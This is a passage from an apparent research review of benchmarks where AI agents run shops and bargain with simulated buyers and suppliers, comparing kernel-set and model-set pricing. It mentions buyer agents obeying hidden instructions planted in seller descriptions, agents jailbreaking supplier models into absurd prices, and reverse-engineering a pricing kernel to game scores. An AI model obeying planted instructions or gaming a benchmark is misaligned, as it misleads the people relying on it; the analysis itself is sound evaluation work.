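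Some of the response to discounts came from the prompt's wording. The normal prompt announced a discount and gave the original price. With the personas already removed, removing this wording reduced the average elasticity from 0.89 to 0.48. The effect may be realistic, since real shops advertise their discounts, but an agent that lowered a price without announcing it would gain much less than the table suggests.

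RetailSim also reproduced differences between customers. Women bought products aimed at women 23 percentage points more often than men did, but the prompt asked buyers whether the product suited someone of their gender. Without that question and the persona, the gap fell to about one point.

Buyers described as price-sensitive had an elasticity of 2.58, compared with 0.76 for the others. The ratio between the groups was still 2.25 after Choi and colleagues removed the personas and the discount wording. They take this as evidence that price reasoning is built into the models. But two groups with identical instructions should respond alike, so something must still have distinguished them, perhaps the earlier conversation with the seller.

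Only the simulated reviews were compared directly with real data. Across products, average simulated ratings had a correlation of 0.60 with real Amazon ratings. The simulated buyers were given the content of real reviews without the stars, so the comparison tests whether a model can turn a described experience into a rating. No test compared purchase rates or elasticities with those of real customers for the same products.

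### When model buyers meet model sellers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a market in which up to 100 buyers deal with 300 restaurants or building contractors, all played by language models. Each buyer acts as an assistant that searches, asks questions and pays on behalf of a customer, rather than imitating a human shopper, so the researchers compare its purchase with the best one available.

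A customer might want two dishes and outdoor seating. If the dishes normally cost $12 in total, the simulator sets the value of a complete order at twice that, $24. Buying at $12 leaves the customer $12 better off, and buying the same order for $10 leaves them $14 better off. If the restaurant has no outdoor seating, the order is worth nothing and the customer loses the whole price.

When the simulator gave each buyer the three most suitable businesses, the best models came close to the maximum total benefit. They did worse when they had to search for themselves, and even worse when the search returned more results. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 cut the benefit by 4 per cent for GPT-4o and 65 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, regardless of how many they found.

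The buyers' largest bias favoured whichever seller replied first. Depending on the model and market, buyers accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that a fast reply gave a seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. An agent running a shop in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from cutting its prices.

As buyers, GPT-4o and two smaller models also paid a restaurant more often when its description contained invented awards or hidden instructions to the buyer. These tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

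### Scoring an agent by what models buy

A business test could use language models as buyers in place of a demand formula, but the score would depend heavily on which model played them. In another RetailSim experiment, five models played buyers without personas and considered the same 120 products from the same five sellers. Qwen3-235B bought 87 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 bought 51 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2 spent $11,425 in total, while GPT-5.4 spent $6,185. Some sellers did well with one buyer and badly with another, so changing the buyer could change the ranking of the agents as well as their profits.

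An agent can also raise its score through conversation. In tests by Choi and colleagues, sellers told to be assertive made a sale 55.8 per cent of the time, compared with 46.6 per cent for passive ones. That difference is slightly larger than the effect of cutting the price from 10 per cent above the original to 10 per cent below it. Persuasion matters in real shops too, but nobody has established that simulated buyers are as persuadable as people. Suppliers played by language models have the same weakness.

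Cost may also matter. A RetailSim buyer played by GPT-5.4 costs 14 to 20 cents, including the pitch and conversation. At 50 customers a day, each run of a simulated year would cost about $2,600 to $3,700, compared with $30 to $50 for Qwen3-235B and almost nothing for a formula.

Model customers are therefore most useful for choosing which products or ideas to test on people. Even then, a model that matches human answers for one product may not match them for the next. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) recommends collecting some human answers in each new study and using them to correct the simulated ones statistically. To correct estimates of price elasticity, the human data would have to come from a price experiment. An agent's score needs even more checking against people, because the agent will look for whatever makes the simulated customers buy, including prices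 and sales talk that no earlier comparison with people has covered.

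## Who decides what a simulated supplier says and charges

When an agent writes to a simulated supplier, a language model usually writes the reply. In Vending-Bench, that model also sets the price, so the price can depend on how the agent words its request. In E-Commerce Bench, a program called the negotiation kernel sets every price and decides whether to accept an offer. A language model called the renderer only puts those decisions into words.

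### GPT-4o as the wholesaler

The suppliers in Vending-Bench are real wholesalers, but GPT-4o writes their emails. It bases each reply on what Perplexity finds about the company and what the agent has asked for.

The advantage of this design is that the agent can write whatever a real shopkeeper might write. In the Red Bull order described earlier, Claude 3.5 Sonnet addressed the supplier as Patrick, cited "current financial constraints" and asked to change an order. A program with fixed rules would need another way to interpret such a message.

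The simulator stores the numbers GPT-4o makes up for customer demand, but Backlund and Petersson don't describe any stored numbers for suppliers, such as a wholesale cost or a minimum price. The wholesale price is whatever the agent and the supplier agree on by email, and nothing in the published design stops GPT-4o from agreeing to a price close to zero.

### A supplier run by rules

In E-Commerce Bench, every product has a price floor that the agent never sees. One supplier, Ridge Express, sells a herbal remedy with a public reference price of ¥199.75. The supplier quotes ¥149.81, and the floor is ¥101.27. The bargaining range, from the floor to the reference price, is ¥98.48.

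Each time the agent makes an offer, the kernel goes through three steps:

1. It never accepts an offer below the floor. It accepts a higher offer with a probability that rises with the price, the supplier's urgency and the number of rounds so far.
2. From the fifth round on, it may end the negotiation if the offer is below the floor.
3. Otherwise, it makes a counter-offer.

The counter-offer moves the supplier's last quote part of the way to the floor:

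> new quote = last quote − share × (last quote − floor) + a random amount

The quote can never rise, and it can never fall below the floor. In each round, the supplier gives up a share of the remaining gap. That share starts at 0.12 plus 0.28 times the supplier's urgency, which ranges from 0 to 1. The kernel adds 0.10 for a conciliatory supplier or subtracts 0.10 for an aggressive one, then subtracts a penalty that grows with the size of the agent's recent concessions. For the herbal remedy, the share is about 42 per cent for the most accommodating type of supplier and 16 per cent for the toughest honest type. If the agent raises its offer by ¥10 a round, those figures fall to about 40 and 4 per cent. Fan and colleagues cite research showing that fast concessions also put people at a disadvantage.

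Honest suppliers come in six types, and suppliers of the same type bargain identically. About a quarter of all suppliers are fraudulent, and they all use versions of the toughest type. The rule about ending negotiations rarely matters, because two-thirds of completed negotiations took three messages and none went past round seven.

To make, accept or reject an offer, the agent includes a short block of structured text in its message giving the action, product, price and quantity. A parser sends these blocks to the kernel and the rest of the message to the renderer. Arguing for a lower price without including a block has no effect on the price. The only purchase the agent can make in ordinary prose is a ¥1,000 membership that some fraudulent suppliers offer.

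The renderer is a small language model. Its prompt contains the supplier's catalogue, up to four recent messages, a record of past deals, the supplier's honest or fraudulent label and the kernel's decision. The decision appears under a heading that includes the words "DO NOT OVERRIDE". For a counter-offer, the kernel also supplies a tone.

The program enforces the kernel's price even if the renderer doesn't follow this instruction. When the agent accepts a quote, the program compares the price in the agent's block with the kernel's last quote and rejects the deal if they differ by more than ¥0.005. That is half of the smallest unit of Chinese currency, so the check allows only for rounding. If the renderer wrote ¥11.67 instead of ¥116.74, the agent could not buy at the lower price.

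### One message, two suppliers

On day 83 of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to buy another 50 units of the herbal remedy, for which it had last paid Ridge Express ¥103.11 each. It offered ¥102 and then ¥103.11, and received counter-offers of ¥131.44 and ¥118.92. It then made a "final" offer of ¥110 and promised "immediate payment and ongoing rolling demand".

The parser sent the kernel GPT-5.6 Sol's offer of ¥110 per unit for 50 units. The offer was above the price floor, so the kernel could have accepted it. Under the published equations, the chance of acceptance was between about 20 and 65 per cent, depending on the type of supplier. The offer failed the random draw, and the kernel set a new quote of ¥116.74 per unit. The renderer wrote a message with thanks for the offer and the new price. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted, at a total cost of ¥5,837. Its promises of quick payment and future orders could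 not have helped, because the kernel never received them.

In Vending-Bench, the agent would send the same message by email, and GPT-4o would read the promises together with the offer. It might insist on its earlier price, suggest a compromise or agree to ¥110, and its answer could change from run to run. It could also agree to ¥90, which is below Ridge Express's floor. The agent would then have to email the order, with the quantity, a delivery address and an account number to charge.

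| | Vending-Bench | E-Commerce Bench |
|---|---|---|
| How the agent makes an offer | In any words | In a structured block |
| What sets the price | GPT-4o | Kernel |
| Lowest possible price | No stated limit | The product's floor |
| What arguments can change | Price and wording | Wording only |
| When the reply arrives | The next day | The same day |
| Supplier differences if the agent acts identically | Prices, decisions and wording | Wording and advertised delivery times |

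### Luck and persuasion

One reason to take pricing away from the language model is to make runs comparable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five Vending-Bench runs ended with an average of $2,218, but the worst ended with $476, less than it started with. The failures Backlund and Petersson describe come mainly from the agents' own mistakes, but luck with suppliers may have widened the gap between runs. In the earlier drink example, a supplier charging $0.40 in one run and $0.80 in another would change the year's profit by nearly $900, even if the agent managed both equally well.

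Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *TERMS-Bench* that when two language models bargain with each other, the result reflects both the tested model's skill and its opponent's peculiarities. To address this, they used the kernel that Fan and colleagues later adapted, with GPT-5.2 writing the messages. Each of 13 models took part in the same 1,800 negotiations, half as buyer and half as seller, with the same hidden limits and random draws. In a third of the negotiations, no price was acceptable to both sides, so the right decision was to leave without a deal.

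Fixed rules also help explain why an agent did badly. Because Zhang and colleagues know exactly how the opponent behaves, they can calculate the best possible strategy and measure how far each model falls short of it. They can also repeat a negotiation after telling the model its opponent's hidden limit, urgency and attitude. If the model then does much better, uncertainty about the opponent was holding it back; if not, it has trouble using what it knows.

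The other reason is that an agent may be able to talk suppliers into absurdly low prices. Averaging over more runs reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't remove this advantage, because the agent can gain from it in run after run. Fan and colleagues warn that such a test becomes a "jailbreaking contest", in which agents compete to talk a model out of its instructions.

### How well models play a seller

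Experiments with language models as sellers support both concerns. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over cars, electronics and property. Some sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost, although they had been told never to do so. GPT-4o judged from the conversation whether the two sides had made a deal, so some apparent violations could be misreadings.

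*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) reports that sellers played by small OpenAI models often revealed their price floor early, against their instructions. Deals involving two of the models tended towards that floor, $225,000. People bargaining over the sale settled at about $230,000, the middle of the range acceptable to both sides.

Newer models may be better at protecting their price floor. In one example from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, selling a loaf of bread with a floor of $1.32, claimed that it couldn't go below $2.30 and complained that the buyer's offer of $1.50 barely covered its costs. A real trader might well bluff like this. However, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that model sellers were generally more accommodating than buyers. Final agreements depended heavily on opening offers and much less on what each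 side valued.

Changing the seller's model can affect prices more than changing the buyer's. Zhu and colleagues found that with GPT-3.5 as the seller, the average discount varied by only 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, it varied by as much as 14.9 points between sellers. These models are old, but if the pattern still holds, replacing GPT-4o as the supplier in Vending-Bench could change wholesale prices more than replacing the agent would. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) reports that prompting models to take on different personalities also changed the final price, the chance of a deal and the amount of conflict.

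### Wording still affects the agent

E-Commerce Bench also uses random draws to set prices, but each draw depends only on the supplier, the product and how many times the agent has already bargained with that supplier over it. An agent that makes the same offers therefore gets the same prices. The renderer's wording and the delivery times in suppliers' catalogues can still change between runs.

Fan and colleagues conclude that any difference in outcome comes from the agent. This is slightly too strong, because an agent may respond to a warmer or firmer message with a different offer, which will lead the kernel to set a different price.

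TERMS-Bench gives some evidence that tone affects how well models bargain. Zhang and colleagues compared opponents that followed the same pricing rules, some writing in a tone that usually reflected their attitude and others always sounding neutral. All 13 models did worse against the more expressive opponents, by 0.9 to 6.3 per cent of the bargaining range, although four of these differences could be due to chance. The tone couldn't change the opponent's rules, so any loss must have come from how the models reacted to it. A different renderer might therefore change scores in E-Commerce Bench, even though it cannot change a price directly.

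Identical suppliers also leave the randomness of the agents themselves. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs and survived the other three.

### Tactics the kernel cannot reward

Real suppliers can be persuaded too. Shop owners routinely bargain for better prices by ordering more, paying early, promising regular business or showing a rival's quote. A test that doesn't reward these tactics will underrate an agent that is good at them.

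The published kernel calculates prices from the offers so far, the round, the supplier's type and the price floor. It doesn't use the quantity, so an order for 5,000 units gets no better price than an order for 50. The renderer receives a record of past deals, but the kernel doesn't use it to set prices. The floor is set for each product, so all honest suppliers of the same item have the same floor. Real wholesalers have different costs, which is one reason for a shop to compare them.

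Zhang and colleagues based the original kernel on bargaining research but did not fit it to records of real negotiations. They describe it as a tool for diagnosing agents, not a model of human behaviour, and leave studies with people to future work.

Persuading GPT-4o to lower a price may be very different from persuading a real wholesaler, because only the wholesaler loses money by selling below cost. A test designer would need to show that the arguments that persuade GPT-4o also work on people before treating low prices from simulated suppliers as evidence of commercial skill.

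Fixed rules have weaknesses too, because an agent could work them out. In all 60 product categories, the catalogue price is halfway between the floor and the reference price, apart from rounding. An agent that discovered this could estimate the floor by doubling the catalogue price and subtracting the reference price. For the herbal remedy, this gives ¥99.87, only ¥1.40 below the true floor.

The acceptance rule makes this knowledge valuable. Under the published equations, a first offer of ¥102 for the herbal remedy has a 30 to 40 per cent chance of success with any honest supplier, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for an offer at the full catalogue price. Offers below the floor cannot end the negotiation before the fifth round, so an agent can start low and raise its offer slowly. As printed, the equations also allow a supplier to reject an offer and then quote a lower price. An agent that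 used these patterns would pay less, but it would have learned how the kernel works rather than how real wholesalers behave.

A designer could combine the two approaches by letting a language model negotiate while a program rejects any deal below a stored minimum price. This would prevent absurdly low prices and leave some room for persuasion. Prices would still vary between runs and depend on which model played the supplier.

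### Suppliers without conversation

StoreBench avoids the problem by leaving out bargaining. Raghuvanshi and colleagues give the agent a market of 40 vendors and about 5,200 items. Vendors differ in price, delivery time, minimum order, defect rate and reliability. The agent can search the catalogue, read a vendor's profile and place an order, but it has no tool for messaging vendors.

Prices drift randomly within limits. Scripted events can also withdraw items, delay deliveries or change the prices of all goods from one country. The platform announces some events in advance, while others can be detected only through vague rumours in the trade press or the store's own sales. If an agent repeats the same actions in the same scenario, the store's accounts are byte-for-byte identical.

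The agent still has to choose reliable vendors and order early enough, which is hard for current models. In 26 per cent of 693 trials, they bought too little or too late, or neglected some products, and lost sales. In 60 trials, they never placed an order with a vendor.

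## How well agents bargain over price

To judge how well an agent bargained, a tester has to know the lowest price the supplier would have accepted. E-Commerce Bench stores this price floor for every product, so Fan and colleagues can compare each deal with the best one available.

### Dividing the range with Ridge Express

For the herbal remedy from Ridge Express, the bargaining range is ¥98.48, from the price floor of ¥101.27 to the reference price of ¥199.75. The score for a deal is the share of that range the agent keeps:

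> share captured = (reference price − price paid) ÷ (reference price − price floor)

| Price paid | Profit per unit at the reference price | Share captured |
|---|---|---|
| ¥149.81 (opening quote) | ¥49.94 | 51% |
| ¥125.00 | ¥74.75 | 76% |
| ¥115.00 | ¥84.75 | 86% |
| ¥101.27 (floor) | ¥98.48 | 100% |

An agent that accepts the opening quote without bargaining captures about half the range, because the kernel's opening quotes for every product average halfway between the floor and the reference price. A score of 0.50 is therefore the baseline. Getting the price down to ¥115 raises the profit on each unit by 70 per cent.

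Conceding quickly is costly, because the kernel then lowers its quote by less. Suppose two agents bargain with a supplier of the toughest honest type, and both start by offering ¥102. One then raises its offer by ¥2 a round and the other by ¥10. If the supplier rejects their first three offers, the slower agent faces a quote of about ¥132 and the faster one about ¥139, ignoring the random part of each quote. By then the slower agent has offered ¥106 and the faster one ¥122. The supplier is more likely to accept the higher offer, but the agent then pays more.

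This rule explains only a small part of how Ridge Express responded to GPT-5.6 Sol's offers on day 83. Ridge Express gave up 41 per cent of the remaining gap to its floor when GPT-5.6 Sol raised its offer by ¥1.11, but only 12 per cent when it raised its offer by another ¥6.89. Even for the toughest type of supplier, the rule accounts for only about 3 of the 29 percentage points between those figures. The rest must come from the random amount in each quote.

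Holding firm works so well that a very simple policy should beat every model Fan and colleagues tested. The agent would offer ¥102 three times and, if the supplier still hadn't accepted, take its latest quote. Under the published equations, again without the random amounts, this would capture an average of about 85 per cent of the range from the toughest honest type of supplier and 98 per cent from the most accommodating. The agent would need a good estimate of the floor, but the catalogue prices almost reveal it.

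### What 18 models achieved

Claude Opus 4.7 captured the largest share of the range, 81 per cent, and Kimi K2.6 the smallest, 60 per cent. An agent can get 50 per cent without effort, so Opus 4.7 won about three-fifths of what bargaining could add, and Kimi K2.6 about a fifth.

| Model | Share captured | Deals per year | Final assets (thousand yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 74 | 259 |
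| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78% | 65 | 190 |
| Fable 5 | 77% | 177 | 805 |
| Qwen3.8-Max-Preview | 71% | 230 | 416 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 288 | 702 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67% | 282 | 1,431 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66% | 221 | 498 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 60% | 49 | 70 |

The order of the top three is uncertain, because each model had only five runs and Opus 4.7's share varied by about 10 points from run to run. None of the three accepted an opening quote, while Kimi K2.6 did so more often than any other model. Only about 5 per cent of all deals with honest suppliers closed at the opening quote or above, so most of the difference between models comes from how far they bargained the price down after refusing it.

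The type of supplier affected the share captured much less than the choice of model did. Averaged over all the models, the share differed by 5 points between the easiest and toughest honest types, compared with more than 20 points between the best and worst models. The toughest type also received only 5 per cent of the money, although it makes up 11 per cent of honest suppliers.

Almost every completed negotiation produced a deal. Of the 12,060 completed with honest suppliers, only 73 failed, and the agent refused the deal in 72 of those. The kernel makes failure unlikely because a supplier never walks away from an offer above its floor, and every product has a price acceptable to both sides. These figures exclude the roughly one in nine negotiations that agents started but never finished.

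### Paying more the second time

When an agent buys an item at a good price, the purchase shows that the supplier can afford to sell at that price, so over a year the agent should be able to pay the same or less on later orders. Fan and colleagues tested this with 8,647 repeat orders, each for an item the agent had already bought from the same honest supplier.

For each repeat order, the researchers measured how much more the agent paid than its lowest earlier price. Suppose it pays ¥103, then ¥110, then ¥117. It overpays by ¥7 on the second order and ¥14 on the third, an average of ¥10.50. That average alone doesn't show whether the agent got worse, because prices that vary at random also produce some overpayment. So the researchers kept the same prices but shuffled their order 400 times. This example has only six possible orders, and the average overpayment across them is ¥5.83. Dividing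 ¥10.50 by ¥5.83 gives a ratio of 1.8. A ratio of 1 means the agent overpaid as much as it would on average if the same prices came in random order, and falling prices give a ratio of 0.

Sixteen of the 18 models had ratios above 1, and 15 of those were too far above 1 to be explained by chance. The median was 1.37. Only Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, which comes from the same Alibaba team that built the test, did clearly better than a random order, with 0.83. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.92, which could be due to chance.

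A high ratio doesn't always mean a large loss. Fable 5 had a ratio of 1.57, but its prices varied so little that it overpaid by only about 4 per cent of the range, or ¥3.50 a unit on the herbal remedy. GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower ratio, 1.22, but overpaid by about 10 per cent of the range.

Fan and colleagues suggest three possible reasons why agents don't improve, and their data can't separate them:

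- The program deletes the oldest messages when the transcript gets too long, so an agent may lose the record of a good price.
- Agents can save prices in notes that survive this deletion, but only 2 per cent of their tool calls involve the notes.
- The models aren't trained during a run, so they can improve only by reasoning about their own records.

Forgetting can't be the whole explanation. On day 83, GPT-5.6 Sol quoted its previous price to Ridge Express and still paid ¥13.63 more. Note-keeping doesn't predict the ratios well either. Gemini 3.5 Flash had one of the two best ratios but used its notes only 13 times a year, although GPT-5.5, which used its notes most (135 times a year), had a ratio of 1.04, and Qwen3.5-Plus, which never used them, had the worst ratio, 1.86.

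The test could also give this result even if the agent makes no mistakes. Prices are partly random, and a sensible buyer goes back to suppliers whose first price was good. Some of those first prices were low by luck, so the next ones tend to be higher. A sensible buyer also drops a supplier whose price has risen, so the last price from that supplier is a high one. Both habits put low prices early and high prices late, which raises the ratio. Fan and colleagues' shuffle doesn't correct for this, so the ratios probably overstate how badly agents use what they have learned.

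### Why the best bargainer finished eighth

Claude Opus 4.7 came only eighth in final assets, mainly because it closed 74 deals a year, compared with 282 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished first. If every deal had been for the same quantity of the same product, GPT-5.6 Sol would have gained about three times as much in total from its suppliers, even though it kept a smaller share of each range.

On the herbal remedy, capturing 81 per cent of the range instead of 67 per cent raises the profit per unit from ¥66 to ¥80, or by about a fifth. That gain is too small to make up for losing a quarter of the deals. Opus 4.7 didn't spend much of its time bargaining, since only 5 per cent of its tool calls were messages to suppliers. About 70 per cent of its calls were for shipping orders or skipping to the next day, compared with 30 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which made more than three times as many calls.

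The bargaining score also gives a deal for five units the same weight as a deal for 500, so an agent can score well by closing a few excellent deals while leaving most of its shelves empty.

The price gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 is larger in Vending-Bench 2, where language models play the suppliers, than in E-Commerce Bench. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. In E-Commerce Bench, going by their average shares, Opus 4.7 would pay ¥120 for the herbal remedy, only 11 per cent less than Opus 4.8's ¥135. The price floor there limits how much a better bargainer can gain. Vending-Bench 2 has no such known limit, so part of the larger gap may come from Opus 4.7's skill at persuading a language model.

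The two tests also rank Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in opposite order. Opus 4.8 earned much less in Vending-Bench 2 but finished E-Commerce Bench with almost twice the assets of Opus 4.7. A likely reason is that a single vending machine has limited sales, so the agent has to increase its profit on each item, while an agent with four online stores can grow by trading more.

Andon Labs suspects that too much reasoning hurt Opus 4.8's performance. At its highest reasoning setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning text as Opus 4.7 and had to condense its history more than twice as often, which may have caused it to lose more information. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7.

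Agents can also get low prices by looking for suppliers that are cheap from the start, instead of haggling. Andon Labs noticed earlier that Gemini 3 Pro preferred this approach. It makes sense in Vending-Bench 2 and in real life, but it would achieve little in E-Commerce Bench, where all honest suppliers of an item have the same price floor and the same average opening quote.

### Models that nearly always agree

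Models also rarely leave without a deal in controlled experiments outside the shop simulators. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand negotiated a quantity and a total payment with a seller who lacked that information. The models agreed 98.9 per cent of the time, and their contracts produced 95 per cent of the highest possible joint profit.

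The agents were slow to agree, however, taking about three rounds where ideal players in game theory would average 1.25. Each round of delay reduced the value of the deal, and the total loss was 21 to 34 per cent of the possible profit. Delay does much less harm in E-Commerce Bench, where a message takes only a small part of the working day, so an agent there can hold out for longer.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, between 97.5 and 100 per cent of negotiations ended in a deal. Zhang and colleagues likewise found in TERMS-Bench that leading models closed nearly all the deals they could but differed in how much they gained from them. A test that counted only completed deals would therefore hardly distinguish between models.

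People seem to be less agreeable than language models when bargaining. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people, language models and Bayesian agents (programs that calculate the best offer from probabilities) in the same trading game. The Bayesian agents pushed for the most profit and often rejected offers. People made concessions guided by a sense of fairness, while the language models traded cautiously and accepted most offers. Total gains could be similar even when behaviour was very different.

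Few of these experiments have a model bargain directly with a person. Liang and Xu describe one by Chen and Huang, in which people acted as retailers and language models as their suppliers. The negotiations followed many of the patterns seen when two people bargain, but the models behaved consistently only when the researchers told them the minimum profit to accept. This result gives some support for giving simulated suppliers a stored price floor.

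### Weaker models against stronger ones

A weaker model usually gets a worse price when bargaining with a stronger one. Zhu and colleagues measured this using 39 products that every pair of models in the comparison had traded. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models tested, was both buyer and seller, the average discount from the retail price was about 6 per cent.

| Buyer | Seller | Average discount | Change in average price |
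|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | +2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | −6.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | −14.1% |

A weak seller appears to lose far more than a weak buyer, in large part because of how the test was designed. Both sides knew the retail price, so a buyer that didn't bargain at all would usually have paid only about 6 or 7 per cent more than DeepSeek-R1 did. A seller could cut its price by much more than that. The last column also understates the harm to sellers, because it measures the change in price, not profit. If a product costs the seller 70 per cent of its price, a 14 per cent price cut removes almost half the profit.

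Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) found a more even effect with real goods. For a week, Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, who gave instructions beforehand but could not step in. In some versions of the market, Claude Opus 4.5 represented a random half of the employees, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, represented the rest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are large differences given the median price of $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

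The employees rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, with averages of 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. A business owner might therefore not realise that a better agent would have got better prices.

A model's capability doesn't fully predict how well it bargains. When two copies of the same model bargained in Liang and Xu's experiment, the buyer's average share of the profit was 40 per cent for OpenAI's models, 50 per cent for Google's and 70 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen models. As a seller against the other companies' best models, Qwen's best model kept 27 per cent, while Google's kept 48 per cent. Within OpenAI's range, the stronger model did better. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent from a GPT-5.2 seller, while the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2 per cent.

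These differences matter for any simulator whose suppliers are language models. If the two sellers' shares carried over to a range as wide as Ridge Express's, replacing a Google supplier with a Qwen one would save the agent about ¥21 a unit, even if the agent bargained no better. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) points out that the share an agent captures depends on both bargainers.

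### Opening offers, patience and tone

The opening offer in a negotiation strongly influences the final price. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), buyers got a lower average price when they made the first offer than when the seller did. Models' opening offers can depend heavily on their instructions. Most buyers in *LLM Rationalis?* opened at $225,000 for a house, the target price in their prompt. This was also the seller's minimum price, so a good opening offer in that test is weak evidence of skill.

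*Used Car Salesbots?* found that the better-informed side consistently got the smaller share of the gain from a deal. When only the seller was well informed, Claude Opus 4.7 as the buyer got about 70 per cent of the gain. When only the buyer was well informed, the seller got about 65 per cent. Perhaps an informed model makes a reasonable first offer, while an uninformed one asks for far too much and so moves the price in its favour. If so, telling an agent more about its suppliers' costs could make it bargain worse.

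Liang and Xu told both sides how much each would lose from delay. These figures accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that the experimental settings explained. The party with less to lose from waiting can hold out for more, and an owner can use this by telling an agent to act as if the business were more patient than it is. Being able to use words also affected the split. The buyer's share rose from 42 to 51 per cent when two copies of GPT-5-mini could exchange only numbers.

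The evidence on tone is mixed. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) reports on a competition in which people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals, while more dominant ones tended to claim more of the value. In Project Deal, Anthropic found that employees who asked for aggressive bargaining got no significantly better prices after it adjusted for their higher asking prices. The competition was better suited to finding an effect because competitors were trying to write winning instructions, whereas the employees described a style in a short interview. Project Deal also had only 69 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

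### Deals an agent should refuse

The most serious mistake is accepting a deal that loses money. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted a contract that left one side with a loss in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The rate was 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the strongest. The models knew the formulas for their profits, so a simple calculation would have prevented every loss. Liang and Xu recommend having a program check each contract before a weaker model can sign it.

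Zhu and colleagues gave buyers a spending limit. In some cases the limit was below the seller's cost, so the right decision was to walk away. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its limit in 11.8 per cent of cases, and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent. The stronger models did so less often, but even OpenAI's o3 went over in 2.7 per cent. Some of the weaker buyers instead kept asking for a lower price after the seller had named its minimum, until the negotiation reached the maximum of 30 rounds.

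A generous budget caused other problems. Some buyers revealed their budget when the seller asked, against their instructions. The seller then raised its price towards that figure, and the buyer paid more than the retail price. More often, buyers with plenty of money stopped bargaining once the price was within their budget. The average discount differed by almost 9 percentage points between the budgets that produced the hardest and softest bargaining.

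Smaller models also make errors that a person would find strange. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, GPT-4o mini, acting as a buyer, sometimes lowered its offer from one round to the next. The researchers judged this to be inconsistency, though a person might do it as a threat. Such inconsistency gives the seller little reason to trust any offer.

A shop simulator can hide some of these errors. In E-Commerce Bench, the opening quote is always well below the reference price, so an agent that stops bargaining as soon as a deal looks profitable still makes money on each sale, and its mistake appears only as a lower share of the range. The same habit could put it out of business in a real market, where some opening quotes leave no profit.

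## Dishonest and unreliable suppliers

An agent that gets a bad result from a supplier may have dealt with a hard bargainer, an unreliable supplier or a fraudulent one. A hard bargainer lowers its price slowly but delivers what the agent paid for. An unreliable supplier is honest but may deliver late or go out of business. A fraudulent supplier deceives the agent to get more money. All three look much the same at first because the agent sees only a friendly email and a price.

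Frauds also differ in when an agent can detect them. Inflated prices, membership fees and false deadlines appear in the supplier's messages, so an attentive agent can refuse before it pays. An agent can discover short shipments and defective goods only after it has paid.

| Supplier | What it does | When the agent can tell | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard bargainer | Lowers its price slowly | While bargaining | Hold firm or buy elsewhere |
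| Unreliable | Delivers late or closes down | When goods or replies fail to come | Keep spare stock and a second supplier |
| Fraudulent before the deal | Inflates prices, sells useless memberships, invents urgency | While reading its messages | Refuse |
| Fraudulent after the deal | Sends too few goods or defective ones | After delivery | Start with a small order and check it |

### Bad suppliers in the two tests

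Vending-Bench 2 has four types of supplier, two honest and two adversarial. Epoch AI lists late and failed deliveries among the benchmark's hazards. An unreliable supplier can cost a careless agent as much as a fraudulent supplier can. In one run that Andon Labs describes, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier that had already closed.

Closures do less harm in E-Commerce Bench. Each supplier shuts down after a hidden number of completed orders, between 10 and 20, and then answers every message with a notice that it has closed. Suppliers closed 192 times in the 90 runs. The agent loses no money on a closure, and since all honest suppliers of an item have the same price floor, it can find an equally cheap replacement. Delays come from the simulator's calendar, not from individual suppliers. For example, a five-day logistics shutdown in May makes delivery take five times as long for any order placed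 during it.

Fraud is more common. Of the 576 suppliers in E-Commerce Bench, 152 are fraudulent, with two or three in every product category alongside seven or eight honest ones. Each follows one of five scripts:

- **Membership fee (31 suppliers).** The supplier refuses all orders until the agent pays ¥1,000 for a membership that supposedly brings prices down to about 30 per cent of the reference price. The discount never comes.
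- **Future discount (31).** It promises a price of 20 to 40 per cent of the reference on the next order, then starts the next negotiation from its usual quote.
- **False urgency (30).** It mentions a last batch, a price rise next week or three rival buyers.
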